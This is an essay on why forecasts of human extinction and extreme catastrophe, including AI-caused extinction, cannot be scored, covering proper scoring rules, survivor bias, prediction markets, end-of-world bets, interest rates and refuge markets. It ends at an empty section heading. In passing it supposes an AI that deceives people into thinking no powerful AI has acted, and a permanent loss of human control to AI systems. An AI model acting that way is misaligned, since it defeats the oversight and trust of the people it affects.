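# Why estimates of extinction and extreme-catastrophe risk cannot be scored, and what else could make them credible

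## What does it mean to score a probability?

An extinction-risk estimate is a probability that humanity will die out by some date, either from one named cause, such as artificial intelligence, or from all causes together. Researchers collect such estimates in surveys and forecasting tournaments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance of AI killing all of humanity within a decade. People normally judge a probability forecast by waiting for the outcome and comparing the two. They cannot do this in the usual way for extinction, and researchers disagree about how much to trust an estimate without that check.

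In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. The AI experts' median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, according to a write-up of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute. That was about eight times the 0.38% median of the superforecasters, people chosen for a record of high accuracy on short-run questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially moved the other in four months of discussion. How could anyone find out which group is nearer the truth?

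### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

On ordinary questions a forecaster gets her grade from a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The question first has to reach its resolution, the moment when it receives its official answer. Write p for the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared gap between them:

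Brier score = (p − x)²

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower scores are better. Conventions differ a little. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) adds the squared gaps for "event" and "no event", which doubles the score, and puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Neither change affects which forecaster scores better.

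The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

Under the logarithmic rule, the same 70% forecast scores ln(0.7) = −0.36 if it rains and ln(0.3) = −1.20 if it stays dry, and scores closer to zero are better. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. Someone who gave 1% to an event that then happens has a Brier score of 0.980, and someone who gave it 0.01% has 0.9998, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who gave the event a 0% chance has a Brier score of 1 and an infinitely bad logarithmic score, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes.

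Plenty of other formulas would reward good guesses. Statisticians favour these two because both are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and only by reporting it. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the probability she believes and p the one she reports. Then her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
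= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term of the last line depends only on her belief, so her report cannot change it. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls the first term the divergence, which is the penalty for misreporting, and the second the entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains even for an honest forecaster.

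Scoring a forecast by the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x can reward misreporting. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a score of q + p(1 − 2q). For any q below one half, this is lowest at p = 0, so an expert who believed 3% would do best to report 0%. A cruder rule only checks whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper, because it cannot distinguish forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so 3% and 0.38% would get the same score whatever happened.

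A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe, but that incentive can be small. An expert who believed the probability was 3% but reported 0.38%, perhaps to fit in with the superforecasters, would worsen her expected Brier score by (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. She would therefore lose little by conforming, even on a question that could one day be scored.

### Calibration, and how little one outcome can show

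A score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so tournament organizers average scores over many questions. They also check calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, they take all the events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance and count how many happened. If about one in ten did, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level.

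Calibration on its own is a weak test. Suppose it rains on one of two days. A forecaster who gave a 50% chance of rain on both days is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster, who gave 90% on the wet day and 10% on the dry one, is not, because it rained every time he said 90% and never when he said 10%. Yet he was closer to the truth on both days, and his Brier score of 0.01 is better than her 0.25. The philosopher Alan Hájek mentions this kind of complaint about calibration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*. Scoring rules are a better test because they reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones as well as for getting the proportions right.

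Averages and frequencies both need a supply of resolved questions. With one question, the two estimates of AI extinction would score as follows.

| | Forecast of 3% | Forecast of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no extinction | 0.0009 | 0.000014 |
| Brier score, extinction | 0.941 | 0.992 |
| Logarithmic score, no extinction | −0.030 | −0.004 |
| Logarithmic score, extinction | −3.51 | −5.57 |

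If 2100 arrives and AI has not caused extinction, the lower forecast scores better under either rule. That would not show that the higher one was wrong, because whoever said 3% also gave a 97% chance to this outcome. Extinction would not refute the lower forecast either, since 0.38% allows for it. A single outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0 or 1. The vaguer "non-zero chance" in the news reports is also compatible with any outcome. Testing any other probability requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, and for probabilities this small the record has to be very long.

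### What a probability means when the event happens once

All this assumes that "3%" can describe a future that will occur only once. Some theorists of probability deny this. On the frequency view, an insurer who puts a driver's chance of an accident at 3% a year means that about three in a hundred such drivers have one each year. The number describes a reference class, the set of past cases from which the insurer takes the frequency, rather than any particular driver. We have no past cases of civilisations building advanced AI from which to take a frequency of extinction. A strict frequentist therefore concludes that "3%" has no meaning here and so cannot even be wrong. John Venn, who defended the frequency theory in the nineteenth century, thought that degrees of belief were not a safe basis for a science of inference.

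This position deserves more respect than it usually gets, because it ties each probability to something people can count and makes clear what it means for a forecaster's number to be wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a milder version in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that extinction from AI has no reference class and that subjective probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They grant that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, because no event has a single correct one, and they object to using the numbers in public policy but not to forecasting as an academic activity.

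The subjectivist replies that a probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief, rather than a property of the event. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it as a betting rate. In Hájek's restatement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your credence in an event is p if p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the bet pays one pound, someone whose credence is 3% would buy or sell it for three pence. The definition doesn't require the event to have happened before.

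The prices must also be consistent with one another. Suppose a person prices a ticket on "Anna or Ben wins the election" at 40 pence, a ticket on Anna at 30 and a ticket on Ben at 20. An opponent can buy the joint ticket from her, sell her the two separate ones, and keep 10 pence whoever wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The possibility of a Dutch book is the standard argument that a rational person's credences must be coherent, meaning consistent with one another under the rules of probability.

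Extinction is still a problem for the betting definition of probability. Hájek recalls a man who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Such a bet is worthless to its holder even if the world does end, so we can't infer his beliefs from its price. More exactly, a betting price measures the probability that the event happens and someone pays the prize, and after extinction no one would be left to pay.

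Subjectivists have two ways around this. They can ask what price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not she could ever collect. Or they can follow Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, who derived credences from a person's preferences among options in general. On that approach, what she would give up today to make extinction less likely is evidence of her credence, but only when combined with how bad she thinks extinction would be. Someone who would give up very little may think the risk is small, or may not think extinction would be very bad.

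Some philosophers also give one-off events a probability independent of anyone's opinion. One candidate is physical chance. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, cites President Kennedy's judgement that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. She suggests that our best theories of political systems might recognise such a chance even if physics at the smallest scale is deterministic, but admits that it is hard to specify which theory should supply the number. Another candidate is evidential probability, the degree to which the available evidence supports a hypothesis, which Timothy Williamson defends. A criminal inquiry shows its appeal, because it seems there can be a fact about how strongly the evidence points to a suspect, whatever the detectives think.

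The choice among these views changes what the experts and the superforecasters disagree about. On a strict frequentist view, they disagree about nothing. If probabilities are only credences, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both accurate reports of what each group believes. Calling one estimate nearer the truth before the outcome is known makes sense only if there is a chance, or a degree of support, that the estimates should match.

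The subjectivist reply seems to succeed as a defence of meaning, since people plainly hold stronger and weaker beliefs about events that happen once, and act on them. It does much less to show that one credence is better than another. Credences of 3% and 0.38% are both coherent. Hájek remarks that one could also coherently have a credence of 0.999 that the sentence one is reading rules the universe, and he concludes that a subjectivist needs a further standard that does for credences what truth does for ordinary beliefs. Ramsey suggested frequency, and thought that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. This is calibration again, and it can't be applied to extinction because there are no comparable cases to count.

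### Extinction, existential catastrophe and extreme catastrophe

Discussions of "existential risk" often group together outcomes whose forecasts cannot be scored, though for different reasons. Extinction in the strict sense leaves nobody to do the scoring. The XPT used a looser definition that counted any fall in the human population below 5,000. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, this did not require literal extinction, so a few thousand people could in principle live to see the question resolve, though they would be unlikely to score the forecasts.

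Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential that leaves people alive, such as a collapse from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges. People would be alive to score a forecast of such a loss, but they could not establish that it was permanent. Greaves describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and that AI technology has secretly made impossible to overthrow. Only the inner circle knows this, so everyone else may rationally hope for recovery for the rest of human history. If a forecasting question had asked whether such a regime would take permanent hold by 2100, a revolution in 2150 would show that the answer was no, but fifty more years of dictatorship would not show that it was yes.

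An extreme catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who can check whether forecasts of it were right, provided that everyone has agreed on the threshold. The XPT set it at the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that definitions of a global catastrophe vary, and that one proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, which meets that definition but not the XPT's.

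Forecasters give very different probabilities for catastrophe and extinction. The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI, while the superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Some apparent disagreements arise partly because people are estimating different outcomes. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known figure of 10% for AI is far above either group's estimate of extinction, but Hadshar observes that he was estimating existential catastrophe, which is a broader outcome, over a period that runs to 2120.

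Three obstacles prevent us from scoring these estimates. First, if humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to compare the forecast with the outcome. Second, humanity lives through this century only once, so we have no frequency to check the probability against, even for catastrophes that leave survivors. Third, the record of past disasters may not supply a reliable frequency either, because only survivors can read it and the worst cases may be missing.

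## What happens to scoring when only survivors can keep score?

Suppose a forecaster believes that humanity will go extinct by 2100 with probability p, and reports the probability q. On an ordinary question her Brier penalty would be (1 − q)² if the event happened and q² if it did not. After an extinction nobody is left to hand out the penalty of (1 − q)². She can only ever receive the other one, and she receives it with probability 1 − p, so her expected penalty is

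(1 − p)q²

This is smallest at q = 0, whatever the value of p. The logarithmic score is also best at q = 0, because its expected value, (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is zero there and negative for every q above zero.

A different formula would not help. Under any rule, she gets some score f(q) if people survive and none if they don't, so her expected score is (1 − p)f(q). Her belief p changes the size of this number but not which q is best. A scoring rule that is normally proper is therefore no longer proper when only survivors can apply it.

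When only survivors can keep score, the incentive to report zero is about as strong as the incentive for honesty that it replaces. If someone can score both outcomes, a forecaster who believes the risk is 3% improves her expected Brier score by 0.0009 by reporting 3% instead of 0%. If only survivors keep score, reporting 3% instead worsens her expected score by 0.97 × 0.0009. Either difference would sway few people at 3%, but the penalty survivors record grows with the square of the forecast.

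| Forecast of extinction | Brier score given by survivors | Logarithmic score given by survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | −0.010 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 |

Survivors who rank the forecasters in 2100 will put the lowest estimate first. They would do so even if the real chance had been one half and humanity had come through by luck. Anyone can write out that ranking today, so it can't tell the survivors who was skilful. (Survival is still a little evidence about the probabilities themselves, which is a separate matter from grading the people who stated them.)

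### Extinction questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a website where members of the public post forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In November 2017, a user called jzima (2017) posted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* It is due to resolve on 2 January 2100. About 1,800 people have answered, and the community's forecast is 1%. The forecast was also 1% in January 2025, with a range of 0.1% to 8%.

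In its account of how forecasting works, Metaculus promises to specify questions so carefully that everyone understands "beforehand and afterward" which outcomes count. But if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. One user commented that the best strategy was therefore to "assign the lowest possible probability", since only survivors would award points or care about them. He called the comment pseudo-humorous. Readers of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, later debated it. The reader who quoted it suspected that some forecasters took such advice seriously, and warned others not to defer to Metaculus on these questions.

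Another reader replied that the strategy is hardly worthwhile. He put the chance that Metaculus exists in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user is alive then at 1%, and the chance that such a user still cares about the points at about 15%. Together, these give a roughly one in ten thousand chance that the points will matter to that user, so the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh the expected gain. This seems right for 2100, and the 8% at the top of the range suggests that plenty of forecasters are not chasing points. But the reply defends forecasters' honesty by arguing that the score is irrelevant to them, and a score they don't expect to collect also gives them no reason to work hard on the estimate. The same reader conceded that the strategy might tempt people on questions with nearer deadlines.

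Platforms have trouble with incentives on ordinary questions too. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, is not proper. They also find that Metaculus tournaments, which pay prizes to the top few places, encourage entrants to distort their probabilities to win one. A platform can fix these faults by changing the rule or the prizes, but that would not fix the extinction question, because after an extinction nobody would be left to apply the rule.

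A prediction market replaces points with payouts, but it has the same problem. Traders on both sides put up money, which the exchange holds until the question resolves. A share in "yes" is as worthless as the eclipse bet of 1999, whether its buyer puts extinction at 90% or at 1%. Traders on Manifold, a market that uses play money, looked for exceptions while discussing a question about extinction by 2030. One pointed out that the rules specified biological humans, so if everyone had been uploaded to computers, "yes" would win and its holders could still collect. The price of "yes" on such a market can reflect very little besides odd cases like this, where humans are gone but someone still pays out.

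### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

In all these schemes, the believer is rewarded only after the world ends. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will destroy humanity, made a bet that pays the believer first. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that humans do not control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date.

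Because the first payment happens in every case, belief matters again. Let X be the sum the sceptic pays now, Y the sum the believer repays after T years, and r the yearly rate, after inflation, at which the believer prefers money now to money later. The deal breaks even for him when the present sum, with interest, equals the repayment he expects to make:

X(1 + r)^T = (1 − p)Y, so p = 1 − X(1 + r)^T / Y

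For $100 now against $200 in 13 years, the break-even probability is 50% at a real interest rate of zero. Someone who thinks the end is less likely than that should expect to lose by taking the money. The break-even probability falls to about 35% at a rate of 2%, about 17% at 4%, and zero at 5.5%. Caplan himself described the bet as primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting. A person who pays more than 5.5% above inflation on his debts should accept Yudkowsky's side even if he is sure the world will survive.

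The possibility of default makes the price even harder to interpret. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a chance d that the believer will fail to pay if the world survives. He then expects a repayment of (1 − p)(1 − d)Y, and we can't tell from the terms he would accept how much of his doubt is about the world ending and how much is about the debtor. With d at 20% and a discount rate of 2%, Caplan should have accepted only if he put the risk below about 19%. One of his readers thought the value of the bet depended most on whether both men would remember to settle it in 2030. Another suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his beliefs about AI.

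The advance also benefits the believer only if he spends it, since money he saves to repay the debt does him no good even if the world ends on schedule. And a hundred dollars over 13 years is too little to matter much to either man, so both could accept for reasons that had little to do with money. Yudkowsky said that he did. In a comment beneath the terms, he explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and that he wanted to put Caplan's luck on the side of survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily express "a strong epistemic stance" on his part. It would therefore be a mistake to infer a probability of 35% or 50% from his acceptance.

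*Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that Caplan has since made the bet again, paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists at the start of 2030. A reader of the 2017 post described an older bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, that bet breaks even at a 1% chance that such an AI arrives and humanity survives it, but we can't infer from this how likely the AI is to arrive.

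Paying in advance can work for the Brier score as well as for a single bet. Let a forecaster who reports q pay (1 − q)² today and receive 1 − 2q later if people survive, or pay 2q − 1 if that number is negative. Her total loss is then (1 − q)² if humanity dies out and q² if it does not, as in ordinary scoring, so her best report is again her actual probability, p. But the wait for the later payment distorts her report. If she discounts that payment at 2% a year and the deadline is 74 years off, her best report is about 77% if she thinks extinction is impossible and about 78% if she thinks it has a 3% chance. An organiser could add interest to the later payment, but would have to know each forecaster's discount rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point to tell the two beliefs apart.

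### What interest rates can reveal about extinction

The economist Scott Sumner asked beneath Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan. It hardly does, and people make loans on an enormous scale. Anyone who buys a government bond hands over money now for a payment that is worth something only if the world is still there. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, build an argument on this. If investors expected AI to wipe out humanity they would see less point in saving, and borrowers would have to offer them a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. If investors instead expected AI to make everyone rich, they would also save less, because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person. In the simplest version of the model,

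real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. For the growth half of the argument, Chow and colleagues offer evidence from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates went with higher growth later. For the extinction half they rely on earlier research that links mortality to saving.

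In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to the markets of the time. The ten-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. They concluded that investors did not expect a high probability of either an AI boom or a raised risk of extinction for at least 30 to 50 years. Low rates had not clearly ended by March 2026, when Mercatus Center recorded the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Its episode summary still lists as a topic why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth are not yet visible in interest rates.

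This method can't detect small risks. A 3% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years from 2026, is about 0.04% a year and would add about 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate. The superforecasters' 0.38% would add about 0.005. Bond yields move by more than either amount on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, so they can't settle the disagreement between the AI experts and the superforecasters in the XPT. A belief that the world has an even chance of ending within 13 years would add more than five points, so low rates are some evidence that investors as a whole don't believe this.

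Other critics doubt that interest rates measure these beliefs at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing, which weakens the step from expected growth to higher rates but not the step from expected extinction. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households that expect AI labour to go to whoever is wealthy when it arrives. They compete to build up wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise substantially even though no one fears extinction. According to Blockworks, the risk-free rate in a second paper by Maresca instead falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. If plausible models can predict either a rise or a fall, the level of interest rates is a poor guide to what investors believe about AI.

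The most direct evidence also goes against the simple prediction that bond yields should rise after major AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked American government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Average yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

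Taken at face value, that model implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The extreme outcomes include a world of unlimited plenty as well as extinction. But 0.098 points is more than twice the total yearly risk implied by the AI experts' 3%, so a change in the fear of extinction is unlikely to be the main cause unless investors were far more worried than the experts to begin with. Andrews and Farboodi list other possible causes, including a rise in saving by wealthy households that gain from AI and a belief that AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

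Andrews and Farboodi also show why most other prices would not help. In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson had argued that speculative markets wouldn't price in extinction because it destroys all assets and investors together. Andrews and Farboodi derive a more exact version. If two assets pay on the same future date, a chance p that nobody is alive to enjoy the payment multiplies both prices by 1 − p, so the factor cancels when an analyst divides one price by the other. The price of a share relative to a bond of the same date therefore depends only on what investors expect if they survive. Only the interest rate, which is the price of the future relative to the present, can reflect the chance of extinction.

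Even there, fear of an extreme catastrophe that leaves survivors lowers the yield on safe bonds, because they are especially valuable to someone living through a collapse and so their price rises. Fear of extinction raises the yield, so if investors worry about both, the rate might not change.

### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson himself proposed trading something that stays valuable almost until the end. In *Refuge Markets*, also on Overcoming Bias, he imagined a shelter hidden in a mine, stocked with years of food and power and occupied at all times by forty expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Each ticket would reserve one of the amateur places for a given period. People would trade the tickets years ahead, and their price would rise when traders thought a disaster more likely in that period.

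Ticket prices would also move with interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. To correct for this, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, a later Overcoming Bias post, pairs each refuge with a resort that offers the same spartan living without the protection, such as a cheap hotel with the refuge dug beneath it. The indicator of disaster is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket. Suppose an ordinary stay in either place is worth $100 to a trader, and a place in the refuge during a disaster is worth $1 million because it saves her life. If she puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten thousand, the refuge ticket is worth about two resort tickets. An observer can't infer that probability from the ticket prices without knowing how highly traders value their own survival.

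Hanson was more interested in comparisons, which are less demanding. Traders could buy tickets valid only if a government had started a particular geo-engineering programme, and others valid only if it had not. If a refuge ticket traded for fewer resort tickets in the first case, that would suggest traders expected the programme to make a disaster less likely. He put the cost of a shelter for 36 people at $2 million, or under $14,000 for each person-year of supplies, and accepted that someone would have to subsidise the scheme to get the information.

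Several objections concern whether a ticket would be of use in a disaster. A reader expected those in power to confiscate the tickets in a crisis. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that tickets are relevant only to disasters in which shelters help and people have time to reach one. Hanson answered that prices would be informative as long as holders had a substantial chance of getting in, and that refusals at the door would distort the advice on a policy only if traders expected the policy to affect the chance of being refused. That seems a fair defence of using prices to compare policies, but it doesn't help with estimating the absolute level of risk.

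*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises a problem that would remain even if every refuge honoured every ticket. A trader who overestimates the risk buys tickets year after year and slowly loses money, while one who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster, when it is too late for his loss to correct the price. The survivors' leaderboard has the same problem, with points in place of money. The post suggests a market in near misses instead, since those happen often enough for traders to lose money on errors in either direction.

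Hanson's indicator has a stricter limit, which follows from the cancelling factor in Andrews and Farboodi's argument. Refuge and resort tickets pay out on the same date, so a catastrophe that also kills the people in the refuge makes both tickets worthless, and its probability cancels out of the ratio of their prices. The indicator can therefore reflect only the risk of disasters that people in a well-stocked mine would survive, which excludes extinction in the strict sense.

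### Disasters that leave someone to keep score

Between an ordinary question and an extinction question lie many cases in which somebody might still keep score. Let s be the chance that someone does so after the event, and assume that someone certainly does if the event never happens. The forecaster's expected Brier penalty becomes (1 − p)q² + ps(1 − q)², and her best report is

q = ps / (1 − p + ps)

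Under any strictly proper rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability of the event given that someone is there to score it. She should report her actual probability, p, if someone is certain to survive the event and score it (s = 1), and zero if no one can (s = 0). For values of s in between, she scores best by reporting less than p.

Questions about extreme catastrophe can be scored almost like ordinary forecasting questions. Metaculus forecasters give a 33% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction. Most such falls would therefore leave billions of people alive, some of whom could look up the answer. But these questions set no upper limit on the loss, so a sudden extinction would count too. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% to an AI catastrophe and 3% to extinction from AI. Someone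 who held both beliefs, and would be scored only if humanity survived, would expect to score best by reporting about 9.3% for catastrophe. An organiser can remove this bias by asking separately about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity and leave survivors.

The wording decides other cases as well. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population but took decades, so neither would clearly meet the XPT's five-year limit. The Metaculus questions collected in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* define near-extinction as a loss of at least 95% of the population within 25 years. With today's population, that could leave about 400 million people. No one knows whether they would have the records and time to settle an old forecast, so s is well below 1.

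The most extreme cases are questions that nobody can score, whatever happens. Metaculus asks when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300, and the median answer from 71 forecasters is February 2046. The question lapses if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to check the date if the catastrophe happens.

People would live through a permanent tyranny, or a permanent loss of control to AI systems, but, as with the dictatorship that Greaves describes, they could never establish that it was permanent. If a revolt succeeded, forecasters who had given permanence a low probability would earn their points, but those who had given it a high probability could never earn theirs. An organiser might instead ask about something people can observe, such as whether a single government rules the whole world in 2100. But that government would have to let somebody publish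 the answer, which may make s as small as it is for a near-extinction.

Caplan and Yudkowsky had to write a rule for such cases. Yudkowsky said he cared about what happens to the resources of the cosmos, and the terms let a third party take that into account if the outcome is ambiguous. But Caplan wins outright if ordinary humans are still walking the Earth. The world also counts as not ended if everyone appears to be alive and no powerful AI is known to have acted, even though an AI might be deceiving them. So if people are still alive in 2030 but have permanently lost control of their future, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan the $200.

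## How many trials would it take to tell a good small probability from a bad one?

Suppose an immortal observer could score every forecast of extinction, whether or not anyone else survived. Forecasters would again have a reason to report what they believe, because she could penalise them for either outcome, but she would still learn very little from the result.

One forecaster might put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another at 10%. If humanity is alive in 2100, the first gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two estimates would end with 52% confidence in the lower one. For the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, the ratio is 1.03 to 1, which would raise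 her confidence in the lower estimate from 50% to 50.7%.

She would learn more from extinction, which is ten times as probable under the 10% forecast as under the 1% forecast, and about eight times as probable under the experts' figure as under the superforecasters'. But it can happen only once, and odds of 8 to 1 would still leave her with considerable doubt about which figure was better.

Survival is strong evidence only against forecasts that called it unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2030 a 99% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives to 2030, the evidence favours the second forecast by 99 to 1. Had the first forecast been 50%, the evidence would favour the second by only about 2 to 1. Survival can therefore discredit the most extreme near-term forecasts, but it provides almost no evidence about whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate.

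### Trials needed for 20-to-1 evidence

To do better, the observer needs more trials. Suppose she can watch many planets like ours, each with a true extinction chance of 0.1% and none affecting the others. One forecaster says the chance is 0.1%, another says 1%, and she wants evidence that favours the first by 20 to 1.

Likelihood ratios from independent trials multiply, so their logarithms add. Each planet that survives adds ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905 in favour of the better forecaster. Each planet that dies out subtracts ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303. The average gain per planet is

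0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.0067

Evidence of 20 to 1 is a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 2.996 by 0.00674 gives about 445 planets.

That number is an average, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 445 planets die out. There is a 64% chance that none does, and the evidence then favours the right forecaster by 56 to 1. There is a 29% chance that exactly one does, which reduces the ratio to under 6 to 1. In the remaining 7% of cases, two or more die out and the observer favours the wrong forecaster. If she could observe only the Earth and each trial lasted a century, she would need 44,500 years, and the risk would hardly stay the same for that long.

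The same calculation works for any pair of forecasts.

| True probability | Wrong forecast | Average evidence per trial | Trials for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.0067 | 445 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0141 | 213 |
| 0.38% | 3% | 0.0187 | 160 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 0.0361 | 83 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00067 | 4,470 |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.0100 | 298 |

To settle the disagreement in the XPT, the observer would need about 160 planets if the superforecasters were right and about 83 if the AI experts were. For small probabilities, the number of trials needed to expose a forecast that is ten times too high is about 4.5 divided by the forecast. If a forecaster said one in a million when the true probability was one in ten million, exposing the error would take about 4.5 million trials.

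A better scoring rule would not greatly reduce the number of trials needed. The running total in this calculation is the difference between the two forecasters' logarithmic scores, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, connect that difference to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma concerns tests between two fully specified hypotheses. It shows that, for a fixed probability of wrongly rejecting the first, no test detects the second more often than one based on the likelihood ratio.

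### A hundred million forecasts, or a trillion

In practice, people decide whether to trust a forecaster's small probabilities by looking at her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, argue that a track record cannot justify this trust, because overestimating rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. In their example, one forecaster gives AI extinction a probability of 1% and another gives it one in a million. The first could have the better record because she is slightly more accurate on everyday events, even while overstating rare ones by orders of magnitude.

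They support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each forecast a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is therefore better by construction. They find that a 95% chance of F having the better average score would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks, meaning risks from rare events, is "simply empirically undetectable".

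A footnote gives the reasoning. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, where ε is G's floor, here 0.01. These events make up a fraction ε of the total. On them, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is of the order of ε² and ε³. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance due to luck in a single forecast's score at about 0.1 under either rule. Detecting F's advantage despite this variance takes of the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score, or a hundred million and a trillion when ε = 0.01.

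The footnote's calculation is sound under its own assumptions. The exact variance of a single score is 0.25 for the logarithmic rule and 0.039 for the Brier rule, so "about 0.1" is a fair compromise. The exact advantages are ε²/4 and ε³/3. With these constants included, the number of trials needed is about two trillion under the Brier rule and about two billion under the logarithmic rule, so the essay's figure of a hundred million was, if anything, too low.

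### If both forecasters answer the same questions

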